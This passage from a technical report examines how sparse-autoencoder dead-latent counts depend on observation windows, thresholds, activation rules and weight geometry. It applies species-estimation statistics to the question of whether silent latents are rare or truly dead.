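| Three times | 1,099 | unusable | 1,096 ± 130 |
| Ten times | 2,303 | unusable | 2,148 ± 1,900 |

Smoothing works very well when the window triples but poorly when it grows tenfold. Orlitsky and colleagues prove that smoothed estimators can predict up to a $t$ proportional to the logarithm of the sample size, and that no method that works for every distribution can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Increasing the sample from 10,000 documents to 100 million therefore only doubles this limit on $t$.

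Confidence intervals around the smoothed estimate can also be unreliable. In Eriksson's simulations, which extrapolated from about 1,000 samples to five times as many new ones, nominal 95% intervals contained the true number 15% of the time for words drawn from *Hamlet* and almost never for American surnames. Intervals from an estimator that Eriksson designed to minimize a bound on the worst-case error contained it about 95% of the time in both cases.

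To forecast further ahead, researchers have to assume how the frequencies are distributed. Eriksson studies a simple estimator for power laws, $S\,[(1+t)^{f_1/S}-1]$, where $S$ is the number of latents that have fired. For the auditor's tenfold window it gives about 2,600, which is 13% too high because log-uniform frequencies are not quite a power law. The forecast of 2,303 also assumes a distribution, and holds only if the log-uniform pattern continues among latents that nobody has seen fire.

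### Documents that activate many latents at once

The error figures above assume independent latents, but latents for related concepts fire together. Suppose the window contains one Basque document, and 200 latents fire only there. That document raises $f_1$ from 1,000 to 1,200 and Chao1 from 1,000 to 1,440. Eriksson gives an extreme case in which all animals live in one cave, so an expedition finds either all of them or none, and no useful forecast is possible.

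The Good–Toulmin estimate remains right on average when species appear in groups, but its error can be much larger. As a rough check, Eriksson suggests counting the pairs of species that first appeared in the same sample. If there are few such pairs compared with the number of species found, the grouping hardly matters. Constructing reliable intervals when it does matter is an open problem.

The order of the documents can also make the estimate less accurate. On messages from a social network, Eriksson found that estimators that did well on shuffled data did not necessarily do well on the messages in their true order, because new messages differed from old ones. The auditor can test for this by using the first 5,000 documents to predict how many new latents will fire in the next 5,000. In the example, the answer should again be close to 693.

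A limited literature search found no study that applies these estimators to the latents of sparse autoencoders. The closest uses concern text that language models produce. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many distinct meanings a model's answers could have, including meanings that a small sample missed. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies Good–Turing and Chao1 to pieces of text, and its results depend heavily on which pieces count as the same species. With a strict grouping rule, nearly every piece was new and the total seemed unbounded. With a looser rule, the estimates for individual benchmarks ranged from about 191 to 550. This difficulty doesn't arise with latents because the dictionary already defines the units. Applying the estimators would require only one document counter for each latent.

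### Known width, unknown split

The auditor knows exactly how many latents are silent because the dictionary's width is fixed, whereas Corbet did not know how many butterfly species he had missed. But the auditor does not know how many of the 6,596 silent latents are rare and how many are dead.

Mao and Lindsay (2007) analyze a closer parallel in *Estimating the Number of Classes*, a cholera epidemic in an Indian village. Cases occurred in 55 households, but the infection also reached others without causing a case. It was known which households had no cases, but not which of those had been infected. From the number of households with one, two, three or four cases, Mao and Lindsay estimate that the infection reached 88 households in all.

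The next table shows why the auditor's counts do not determine how many silent latents are rare and how many are dead. Each row is based on log-uniform firing frequencies down to a different minimum, with all remaining latents counted as dead.

| Lowest document frequency | Expected $f_1$ | New latents if the window doubles | Silent but rare | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 13 million | 999 | 690 | 6,600 | 0 |
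| 1 in a million | 990 | 680 | 4,040 | 2,570 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 905 | 600 | 1,820 | 4,870 |

Random variation in $f_1$ is about 30, so the auditor could probably tell the last row from the first. The first two rows look practically the same, although one has no dead latents and the other has more than 2,500.

A larger window would separate these two cases, but not all others. Suppose 2,000 latents each fire in one document in a trillion. The chance that any of them fires in 10,000 documents is at most $2{,}000 \times 10^4 \times 10^{-12}$, or 0.002%. If none fires, the auditor sees the same data as if all 2,000 were dead. The same argument applies to a window of any size if the latents fire rarely enough.

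Mao and Lindsay prove that any method that guarantees a valid upper confidence limit on the number of species must often return infinity, so useful confidence intervals can only be one-sided. For latents, the silent count provides an upper limit. In the example, between about 1,000 (Chao1's estimate of the minimum) and all 6,596 of the silent latents are rare, so the dead share could be anything from zero to about 85%.

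Statisticians often avoid the problem by assuming that nothing has a frequency between zero and some known minimum. Orlitsky and colleagues explain that this assumption is necessary for estimating the total number of species but not for forecasting new ones, because extremely rare species will most likely be absent from the new sample too. For the auditor, the assumption would rule out the latents in question. If "marblewick" occurs in one document in a million, a minimum of one in 100,000 would imply that no latent for it can exist.

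## How the observation window and firing threshold change dead-latent counts

Every published count of dead latents depends on a cutoff for how long a latent may go without firing, or how rarely it may fire, before researchers call it dead. The counts range from 2% to 90% of the dictionary. Different cutoffs, dictionary widths and texts could produce differences this large even between equally good autoencoders.

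### Training-time and evaluation windows

Researchers look for silent latents at two stages. During training, software counts the tokens since each latent last fired and flags the latent when the count passes a limit. A flag usually triggers a repair, such as the extra loss term that Gao and colleagues use. After training, researchers run a sample of text through the autoencoder and count the latents that never fire on it.

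Two other studies use windows of 100,000 tokens. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. In the table, a dash marks a window that was not used to calculate the reported figure.

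| Study | Dictionary | Training-time window | Evaluation window | Counts as dead | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | ReLU; 1, 4 and 34 million latents | — | 10 million tokens | No firing | 2%, 35% and 65% |
| Gao and colleagues | TopK; 16 million latents | 10 million tokens | 10 million tokens | No firing | 7% |
| Gao and colleagues, without repairs | TopK; 2 million latents | 10 million tokens | — | No firing | Up to 90% |
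| He and colleagues | TopK, converted to JumpReLU; 32,768 or 131,072 latents | — | 100,000 tokens | No firing | About 10% |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | JumpReLU; about 131,000 latents | — | 10.24 million tokens, less special tokens | Density below $10^{-7}$ | "Few" |
| Bouzid and colleagues | BatchTopK; 16,384 latents | 100,000 tokens | 500,000 sampled tokens | No firing (training flag only) | 0.5% lacked the examples needed for interpretation |
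| Barez and colleagues | General advice | Throughout training | — | Density below 0.01%, as an example | 10–50% if poorly tuned |

*Llama Scope* found that autoencoders with about 10% silent latents were satisfactory, and used that figure as a rule of thumb to guide training. The paper notes that this share includes both ultra-rare latents and possible training failures, and that it may be higher for wider dictionaries.

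Rajamanoharan and colleagues set a frequency floor of one firing in 10 million tokens and measure densities on 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. If all 10.24 million tokens counted, a latent that fired once would have a density of $0.98\times10^{-7}$, just below the floor, and would be classed as dead. However, they exclude padding and the markers for the start and end of a sequence. If these took up more than 24 tokens per sequence on average, fewer than 10 million tokens would remain, and a single firing would put the latent above the floor.

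A training-time window gives different results from an evaluation window of the same length because the counter restarts after every firing. If tokens are independent, a latent with density $p$ is flagged as dead for a fraction $e^{-pW}$ of training, where $W$ is the window length. With a window of 100,000 tokens, a latent of density $10^{-5}$ is flagged 37% of the time. With a window of 10 million tokens, that latent is almost never flagged, but one of density $10^{-7}$ is flagged 37% of the time. Over the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used to train their largest autoencoder, a latent of density $10^{-7}$ fires about 4,000 times, and about 1,500 of the gaps between firings are longer than 10 million tokens.

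The repairs also change the densities that researchers later measure. Gao and colleagues note that $10^{-7}$ is in some sense the minimum density in their dictionaries, because the extra loss term acts on latents that fire less often than that, although its small weight may let some stay below. Their 7% is therefore the share of latents that stayed silent for 10 million tokens despite a loss term that discourages such silence.

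The number of dead latents also depends on when in training they are counted. With Gao and colleagues' fixes for dead latents, the number rose sharply early in training and then generally fell. When He and colleagues held TopK's $K$ at its final value from the start, some latents first fired only halfway through training, so an earlier count would have included them as dead. Starting with a large $K$ and lowering it over the first tenth of training made latents fire more evenly.

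### Average density and window length

A window that is long enough for one dictionary can be far too short for another, because average density (L0 divided by width) varies widely between dictionaries. A dictionary of 8,192 latents with an L0 of 64 has an average density of 0.8%. The largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues has about 12 million latents that fired during evaluation and an L0 below 300, so those latents have an average density below 0.003%.

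The next table compares this with other dictionaries. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) studies GraphCast, a forecasting model that has positions on the globe in place of tokens. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) uses public autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small language model.

| Dictionary | L0 | Latents | Average density | Firings of an average latent in 100,000 tokens |
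|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray reports (Bouzid and colleagues) | 256 | 16,384 | 1.6% | 1,560 |
| Weather (MacMillan and Ouellette) | 32 | 4,096 | 0.78% | 780 |
| Llama, narrower (He and colleagues) | 50 | 32,768 | 0.15% | 150 |
| Pythia (Li) | 16 | 32,768 | 0.05% | 49 |
| Llama, wider (He and colleagues) | 50 | 131,072 | 0.04% | 38 |
| Claude, smallest (Templeton and colleagues) | under 300 | 1 million live | under 0.03% | under 30 |
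| Claude, largest (Templeton and colleagues) | under 300 | 12 million live | under 0.003% | under 3 |

A latent that stays silent for 100,000 tokens is therefore much more surprising in the X-ray dictionary than in the largest Claude dictionary. By the rule of three, that silence is still consistent with a density of up to $3\times10^{-5}$, which is above the average for live latents in the largest Claude dictionary.

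The average also overstates how often a typical latent fires, because a few very active latents raise it. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of density roughly follows a Gaussian distribution. If one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of ten, the median density is

$$\text{mean}\times e^{-(\ln 10)^2/2} \approx 0.07\times\text{mean},$$

or about 14 times lower than the mean.

The table below applies four published rules to two imaginary dictionaries with this spread. One has 12 million latents and an L0 of 300, and the other has 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50. Tokens are independent, and neither dictionary has any dead latents.

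| Rule for calling a latent dead | 12 million latents, L0 of 300 | 32,768 latents, L0 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No firing in 100,000 tokens | 68% | 13% |
| No firing in 10 million tokens | 9% | 0.1% |
| At most one firing in 10.24 million tokens | 16% | 0.3% |
| Density below 0.01% | 96% | 49% |

For the same reason, the published percentages are not comparable. The wider dictionary looks far worse than the narrower one in every row, and either can look healthy or almost useless depending on the rule. The 13% in the first row is close to the rule of thumb in *Llama Scope*, so a real dictionary could reach that figure with no dead latents, or with many if the densities of its live latents varied less than in this example.

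*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes autoencoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Some of the dictionaries have about a million latents. At the same L0, the average latent in one of these fires about one-thirtieth as often as in a dictionary of 32,768 latents, so the window would have to be about 30 times as long for it to fire as many times. A researcher who applied one window to the whole release would find more silent latents in the wider dictionaries even if all latents worked equally well.

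### Frequency floors

A longer window doesn't help with a frequency floor, because it only measures more precisely which latents fall below it. The effect of a floor on a wide dictionary follows from simple arithmetic. All densities add up to L0, so the number of latents with a density of at least $\varphi$ cannot exceed

$$\frac{\text{L0}}{\varphi}.$$

With an L0 of 300 and a floor of 0.01%, at most three million latents can fire often enough to count as alive. In a dictionary of 33.5 million latents, at least 91% would count as dead, however well training went. Templeton and colleagues found 35% of that dictionary alive in their window, so most of the latents they saw firing would be reclassified as dead. Their dictionary of one million latents is smaller than the limit, so the limit doesn't force any of its latents to count as dead.

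A latent with a low density can still be meaningful. Bricken and colleagues found that a cluster of latents near a density of $10^{-5}$ was mostly interpretable, but a floor of 0.01% ($10^{-4}$) would classify those latents as dead.

The X-ray autoencoder has a rare latent with a clear meaning. It fires on 159 of 500,000 sampled tokens (0.03%) and responds to an elevated hemidiaphragm, in which one side of the muscle under the lungs sits too high. Bouzid and colleagues asked a language model to describe the latent from examples, then use that description to predict which new examples would make it fire. The predictions reached an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. A latent for surgical clips, active on 416 samples, scored 0.96, while one that fired on 99.3% of the samples scored 0.40. Overall, the study found no correlation between how often a latent fires and this score.

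The evidence for the hemidiaphragm latent is weaker than its score suggests, because the test draws its positive examples from the strongest fifth of the latent's firings, about 32 of 159, and gives little information about the rest. Still, the 159 firings are hard to explain if the latent is broken. The latent fires three times as often as a 0.01% floor requires, but a 0.1% floor would exclude it.

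The weather model has a latent that tracks tropical cyclones imperfectly, with an F1 score of 0.48, but the best single neuron scored only 0.01. Cyclones occupy about one position in 10,000, so a latent that fired on exactly those positions would have a density at the 0.01% floor. MacMillan and Ouellette also changed the latent's value while GraphCast forecast Hurricane Ida. Raising it strengthened the predicted storm and lowering it weakened the storm, so the latent affects the forecast even if it rarely fires.

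A floor on firing counts has practical uses. Describing a latent requires examples, and Bouzid and colleagues used 50 to write each description and up to 200 to test it. A latent that fires twice in the available text provides too few. "Too rare to describe from this sample" is a more accurate label for it than "dead", since a larger sample could provide enough examples.

### How activation rules decide which latents fire

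Two autoencoders with the same pre-activations can have different silent latents, even over the same window. The scores below are for three latents on two tokens.

| | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Second token | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Under ReLU, all three latents fire on both tokens because every score is positive. Under TopK with $K=2$, latent C does not fire on the first token because A and B score higher. It does fire on the second, even though its score there is much lower than on the first. Under JumpReLU with a threshold of 2, C fires only on the first token. With a threshold of 3.5, it fires on neither, so a count over these two tokens would list it as silent.

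BatchTopK, the rule that Bouzid and colleagues use, fixes the average number of firings per token over a batch, but not the number on each token. In the example, an average of two allows four firings across the two tokens. The four highest scores are 5, 4, 3 and 1, so C fires on the first token only. If another token with many high scores joined the batch, C might no longer fire. Developers therefore usually replace BatchTopK with a fixed threshold after training, so that the result for one token doesn't depend on the others in the batch.

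TopK also has a threshold in a sense. Gao and colleagues note that their autoencoder without an encoder constant is equivalent to a JumpReLU autoencoder whose threshold changes with each input so that exactly $K$ latents fire. A latent's pre-activation can therefore rise every time its concept appears while the latent stays at zero. When Gao and colleagues looked for latents that matched 61 known properties of text, such as sentiment, they used the pre-activations, so a latent could match a property even on tokens where TopK had set it to zero.

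Small changes can affect which latents fire in a TopK autoencoder. Li set one latent in an autoencoder to zero and checked which latents fired in an autoencoder one layer later. Across five pairs of public TopK autoencoders, the set of firing latents changed in 74% to 89% of cases. When Li reduced the first latent's value by only 10%, the set still changed in 19% to 25% of cases. The highest-scoring latent that did not fire usually scored just below the cutoff.

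He et al. trained their autoencoders with TopK and then converted them to JumpReLU. TopK had forced exactly $K$ latents to fire on every token, and they chose a JumpReLU threshold at which $K$ fire per token on average over the training text. One of their reasons for converting was that a latent should not stay inactive merely because others are stronger. The conversion keeps average L0, and so the total density, the same on that text, which means that if some latents fire more often, others must fire less often. Latents that often scored high but were outranked fire more often after the conversion, while those that fired only where all scores were low fire less often, and some of them may go silent altogether. A list of silent latents made before the conversion may therefore be wrong afterward, even if the average density and the percentage of silent latents stay the same.

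### Specificity and silence at higher thresholds

Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced thresholds to deal with false firings. A latent's pre-activation is high when its concept is present, but it is not always negative when the concept is absent, so ReLU lets through many weak false firings. Lowering the encoder bias would remove them but also shrink the true firings. A threshold removes the weak firings without changing the strong ones.

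A small change in the threshold can greatly change the dead-latent count. Suppose a latent's pre-activations follow a Gaussian distribution on text without its concept. In 10 million tokens of this text, the latent fires about 317 times on average with a threshold 4 standard deviations above the mean, about 3 times at 5, and about 0.2 times at 5.5. Raising the threshold from 5 to 5.5 therefore raises the chance that the latent never fires from 6% to 83%. Losing these firings does no harm, because they are unrelated to the concept.

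To count firings on the concept itself, suppose it appears on one token in a million and raises the average score by 6 standard deviations without changing the spread. The table gives the expected number of firings in 10 million tokens.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | False firings | True firings | Share that are true | Chance of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 317 | 9.8 | 3% | under 0.01% |
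| 5 | 2.9 | 8.4 | 75% | under 0.01% |
| 5.5 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 97% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| 7 | under 0.01 | 1.6 | over 99.9% | 20% |
| 8 | under 0.01 | 0.2 | over 99.9% | 80% |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 5.5 turns a nearly useless detector into a good one but loses about a third of the true firings. Beyond 6, almost no false firings remain, so raising the threshold further only removes true ones. Real pre-activations may take extreme values more often than a Gaussian distribution predicts, in which case the best threshold would be higher.

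If the concept is ten times as rare, a threshold of 5 gives about three false firings for every true one. A threshold of 6 makes 98% of firings true, but leaves the latent silent in 60% of windows of this size. A longer window makes silence less likely without changing the share of firings that are true, because true and false firings both grow in proportion to its length. A lower threshold also makes silence less likely, but a larger share of the firings are then false. If the latent stays silent in a very long window, its threshold may be too high for even the concept to reach, in which case more text will not help.

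JumpReLU training does not choose thresholds to detect concepts as accurately as possible. According to Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the average loss changes with the threshold $\theta_i$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\,E[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta_i} = \Big(E\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x}) \,\big|\, \pi_i(x)=\theta_i\,\big]-\lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i),$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction and $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often scores fall right at the threshold. The first term in the large brackets is the average benefit to reconstruction from firings at the threshold, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each firing. If the benefit is smaller than the penalty, training raises the threshold. It stops moving the threshold when the two are equal. A developer who increases $\lambda$ to get a sparser autoencoder therefore tends to get higher thresholds, and can get more silent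 latents as a result.

If a silent latent's scores never come near its threshold, the factor $p_i(\theta_i)$ is zero and training doesn't move the threshold. In practice, training estimates this factor using only scores within 0.0005 of the threshold, on activations scaled to a mean square of one. Scores below the threshold don't change the latent's encoder weights either. A threshold that is too high for a rare concept can therefore stay too high until the end of training.

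### Text source, context length and excluded tokens

The same autoencoder with the same thresholds will have different silent latents on different data. In the weather model, some latents are active mainly in the northern winter and others in the southern winter, so a sample taken entirely from July could leave the first group silent. One snapshot of the globe has 40,962 positions, so a window of 100,000 positions taken from whole snapshots would cover fewer than three points in time.

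Language models have the same problem, even when L0 hardly changes. He et al. took autoencoders trained on the base Llama model with general text and tested them on the chat version with 4,000 chat histories. They found no significant rise in L0 outside the last layer. But L0 is the sum of all latents' densities, so thousands of latents for topics that never come up in chat could go silent without changing L0 if latents for greetings and requests fired more often.

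Two observation windows with the same number of tokens can contain very different numbers of separate texts. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens, while He and colleagues used up to 1,024. Ten million tokens make about 156,000 contexts at the shorter length but only about 9,800 at the longer one. If the contexts come from different documents, the shorter ones sample more subjects, which matters because firings cluster within documents.

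But short contexts leave out anything that takes more text to develop. Gao and colleagues suspect that 64 tokens are too few to show the most interesting behaviors of GPT-4. A latent for a contradiction between two distant paragraphs could never fire in such a window. Truncating long documents has a similar effect. If the supplier in the earlier example puts "marblewick" on the fifth page of an invoice and the auditor keeps only the first 1,024 tokens, the latent won't fire even though the full invoice contains the word.

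Context length also changes the densities of latents that respond to token position. The densest latent that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 small fires increasingly often toward the end of a context. A latent that fires only on the first token has a density of 1.6% in contexts of 64 tokens, 0.1% in contexts of 1,024, and zero if researchers exclude the first token.

Contexts longer than those used in training can make more latents fire. When He et al. ran their autoencoders on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens each, L0 rose from 50 to 55. This could not have happened under TopK, which fixes the number of firings per token. With a fixed threshold, some latents that were silent in short contexts may fire in long ones because the activation vectors have changed, whether or not their concepts are present. Reconstruction was somewhat worse on these documents, so the extra firings are not necessarily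 meaningful.

Most studies deliberately leave out some tokens. He et al. exclude beginning- and end-of-text markers from training. Bouzid et al. remove the fixed parts of the prompt and all but the last of the 1,369 tokens that represent each X-ray image, because an earlier image token would reflect only part of the picture. This leaves 176 of 4,348 tokens in the example they print, and about 6.5% of tokens over the whole training set.

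A latent's density is hard to interpret without knowing which tokens it was computed over. The hemidiaphragm latent's density of 0.03% covers only the tokens that remained after filtering. If the latent never fires on the removed tokens, its density over everything the model reads is only about 0.002%. It would then pass the 0.01% floor on the filtered tokens but fail it on the full input, even though the latent and the X-rays are the same. If it does fire on removed tokens, the filtered count misses those firings.

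For an audit, the safest sample includes every token that can influence the model's decision. If the invoice firm removes standard footers before counting, and an attacker has hidden the code word in a footer, the auditor will record no firings from a latent that responds only to that word.

### What a count needs to report

Barez and colleagues recommend that studies report the percentage of dead latents together with measures of duplicate latents and of stability between training runs. The percentage needs more detail before anyone can interpret it. A usable entry in the auditor's report might read as follows:

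> After training, 3,100 of 32,768 latents did not fire on 10 million tokens. The tokens came from 9,800 invoices and contracts drawn at random from one year of the firm's files, with each document cut after 1,024 tokens. The count excludes padding and start and end markers. The autoencoder uses fixed JumpReLU thresholds and has an L0 of 50 on this sample. Another 410 latents fired in exactly one document and 190 in exactly two.

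These figures show that the average latent fires about 15,000 times in the window, so a silent latent is either dead or much rarer than average. The number of documents lets the reader account for clustering, and the numbers of latents seen in only one or two documents can be used to forecast how many silent latents would fire in more text. The figures also show that the sample contains no emails and nothing past the first few pages of a long contract. No latent is labeled dead in the entry, because the count alone cannot show that.

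If silent latents were repaired during training, the entry should also include the window used for those repairs, since they affect which firing densities remain. For a converted autoencoder, it should indicate whether the dead latents were counted before or after conversion.

It would also help to store the highest pre-activation each silent latent reached, along with its threshold and the text that produced it. Under TopK, the auditor would instead store the smallest gap between the latent's pre-activation and the cutoff on the same token. A latent that once came within 1% of its threshold on a sentence about an unusual payment deserves more scrutiny than one that never came close, although both have a count of zero.

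## What weights and activation geometry reveal about silent latents

A silent latent still has an encoder direction, a bias (the constant its encoder adds) and a pre-activation on every token. An auditor can use these numbers to judge whether the latent is dead without waiting for it to fire. Researchers first saw the value of these numbers in latents that fire very rarely.

### The ultralow density cluster

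Bricken and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders on a one-layer language model and plotted histograms of the latents' densities on a logarithmic scale. Many of the histograms had two peaks, which were near $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-7}$ in the example they discuss. They named the latents around the lower-density peak the ultralow density cluster. Almost none of these latents were interpretable, unlike the denser ones, though they call this an anecdotal impression.

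In small experiments, density alone often separated the two groups perfectly, but the groups often overlapped in wide dictionaries trained with a strong sparsity penalty. Bricken and colleagues could still separate them by also using two numbers from the weights, the latent's bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder directions. Adding a latent's decoder direction to an activation vector changes that latent's pre-activation by exactly this dot product. A value near 1 means that the latent detects what it reconstructs, while a value near 0 means that its pre-activation hardly changes when its own decoder direction is present.

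In a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper, Neel Nanda described a replication on another one-layer model. He found no dead latents, but more than half had densities below $10^{-4}$, so the dead-latent percentage alone would have made the dictionary look perfect. These rare latents had almost identical encoder directions, although their decoder directions were not almost identical. On one input, 95% of them fired together. Such an input would badly distort the estimators borrowed from ecology.

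The shared encoder direction returned when Nanda trained with a different random seed, which suggested that it reflected something in the language model. He could not work out what the direction meant. When he forced a new autoencoder to avoid it, another cluster formed around a different direction.

These latents may simply be dying too slowly to finish before training ends. Under ReLU, a latent's encoder weights get a training signal only from tokens on which it fires. When a useless latent fires, the sparsity penalty pushes its score down. It then fires less often, so it gets fewer pushes. As a rough model, suppose each firing lowers the density by a small fraction $\varepsilon$. Starting from density $p_0$, the density after $n$ training tokens is

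$$p(n) = \frac{1}{1/p_0 + \varepsilon n} \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon n}.$$

Training for ten times as long therefore lowers the density only tenfold. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion tokens, which gives a density near $10^{-7}$ for an illustrative $\varepsilon$ of 0.1%. They observed that longer training kills more of the cluster, and they describe such latents as "de facto dead". If this is right, a density of $10^{-7}$ in the cluster reflects the length of training rather than how common some concept is.

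The February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) explains the shared direction. The autoencoders subtracted a learned vector from each activation before encoding it. Some of the language model's neurons were only weakly active on all text, so after the subtraction they gave the encoder a nearly constant, nonzero input. A latent can lower its score on every token by putting weights of the opposite sign on these neurons, just as it could with a more negative bias. Nearly all latents had such weights, but those in the ultralow density cluster had almost no others. Anthropic suggests that these latents never learned a useful decoder direction, so each firing pushed their weights on other neurons toward zero.

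The source is an informal research note, but its account fits Nanda's observations well. The weakly active neurons belong to the language model, so the direction stays the same across seeds. Because the encoders are nearly parallel, one unusual vector can push most of their latents above zero at once. That account also implies that a latent's stored bias can understate how strongly training has suppressed it, because part of the suppression is in the encoder weights.

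### Latents that start out dead

Latents can also be dead before training begins. Simon, Adams and Zou trained autoencoders with identical settings on many models for *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. They counted a latent as dead if it was silent on 100,000 held-out examples. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, an early language model, but 72% were on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. On ESM3, a protein model, the share ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the layer.

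The layers with many dead latents had a few dimensions with large, nearly constant values on every token. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An encoder weight of $+0.01$ on that dimension adds 10 to a latent's pre-activation on every token, so the latent always fires, while a weight of $-0.01$ subtracts 10, so the latent never fires.

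In general, let $\mu$ be the average activation vector and $w_i$ the encoder direction of latent $i$. Biases start at zero, so the pre-activation is

$$\pi_i(x) = \underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

The shift is the same for every input, and only the signal depends on the text. Their relative size is

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert},$$

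where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension.

Encoder directions start out as random vectors of length one. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the dot product of such a vector with a fixed vector of length $L$ is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation $L/\sqrt d$. Across latents, the shifts therefore have a standard deviation of $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d$. Across tokens, a typical latent's signal has a standard deviation of $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$. The largest signal in $N$ tokens is about $C$ of these standard deviations, where

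$$C = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$$

and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. A latent stays silent if its shift is too negative for even this signal to overcome, which happens with probability

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The number of dimensions cancels out. The next table evaluates the formula for different numbers of tokens.

| $\gamma$ | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
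|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| 8 | 32% | 30% | 28% | 19% |
| 30 | 45% | 44% | 44% | 41% |

Of the latents that are silent over 10,000 tokens, nearly three-quarters fire within a million tokens at $\gamma=2$, but only about one in seven does at $\gamma=8$. If signals are Gaussian, more text helps very little when $\gamma$ is high.

Under TopK, a latent can also stay silent with a positive score, because others always score higher. When $\gamma$ is large, the latents with the largest shifts win on nearly every token. Simon, Adams and Zou call the others "dead-by-TopK" and derive the approximation

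$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{K}{M}\right).$$

With $K=64$ and $M=8{,}192$, $t$ is 2.42. At $\gamma=8$ and 100,000 tokens, the formula gives 97%. As $\gamma$ grows, the share of latents that ReLU alone would silence approaches 50%, because half of all random directions point away from the mean. Under TopK, the share approaches $1-K/M$, or 99.2%.

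### Tests on 454 layers

Simon, Adams and Zou compared these predictions with the share of silent latents in untrained autoencoders for 454 layers of 19 models, which handled language, images, proteins or DNA. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of silent latents was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK, compared with 1, meaning identical rank order, on artificial data.

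These correlations depend on rescaling every token's activation vector to a common length before measuring $\gamma$. In DINOv3-7B, a large vision model, vector lengths vary so much that without rescaling, layers with higher $\gamma$ appeared to have fewer dead latents.

The ReLU formula also predicts too many dead latents in some layers because their signals are heavy-tailed, with more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution would produce. The largest of 100,000 Gaussian samples is typically about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. In layer 29 of ESM3, the median largest signal across 5,000 random directions was 8.0 standard deviations. The formula would classify a latent whose shift is six standard deviations below zero as dead, but a few inputs in this layer can make it fire. In layers with clearly heavy tails, the formula overstated the share of dead latents by 5% to 9%.

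Heavy tails matter to an auditor because a rare concept can produce them. If "marblewick" strongly moves the activation vector in one direction but appears once in a billion tokens, signals in that direction may look Gaussian in a sample that does not contain it. The formula would then not reflect the much larger values that some inputs produce.

### Recovery, centering and the Evo1 exception

Latents that start out dead can recover during training, even though a silent latent's own encoder weights don't update under either ReLU or TopK. Simon, Adams and Zou found that under TopK, latents with positive scores recover when the values of the selected latents shrink. In artificial data with $\gamma=20$, that recovery took about 200,000 training steps. Latents with permanently negative scores recover only after the autoencoder's bias learns the mean and cancels the shift. When they froze the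 bias, these latents never recovered.

Training moves the bias toward the mean slowly. At $\gamma\le5$, the bias had captured about 99% of the mean after 200,000 steps. At $\gamma\ge30$, it had captured only 50% to 70% after two million steps, and 75% to 90% of latents were still dead. The absolute size of the mean also matters. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both have $\gamma$ near 15 and start with about 98% of latents dead, but AlphaFold3's mean is 160 times as large. After equal training, 98% of latents were still dead on AlphaFold3, compared with 83% on the ESM3 layer.

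Mean-centering, which subtracts the mean from the start, avoids the wait. It reduced the share of latents dead at initialization from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. But in one layer of ModernBERT, a language model, a few tokens with extreme activations distort the arithmetic mean. Subtracting it raised the dead share from 55% to 89%, while subtracting the geometric median, which such tokens barely affect, reduced it to zero.

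Centering also helped autoencoders find concepts. The researchers counted how many of 187 biological properties of proteins had at least one latent that detected them well. On ESM3, an ordinary dictionary with 8,192 latents covered 73. A centered one of the same size covered 127, and a centered dictionary with only 2,048 latents covered 100. The model and the data were the same, so many properties missing from the ordinary dictionary were present in the model. A high share of dead latents is therefore a warning that the dictionary may be missing features, even if every dead latent is harmless.

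The exception was Evo1, a model of DNA. After centering, 73% of its latents were still dead at initialization and about 58% after training. In the layer studied, four of 4,096 independent directions account for 99% of the variation in its activations. Latents that align with those directions nearly always outscore the rest, so the others never reach the top $K$. Whitening, which rescales the activations so that all directions vary equally, left no latents dead at initialization. However, the autoencoder must then reconstruct small variations as accurately as large ones.

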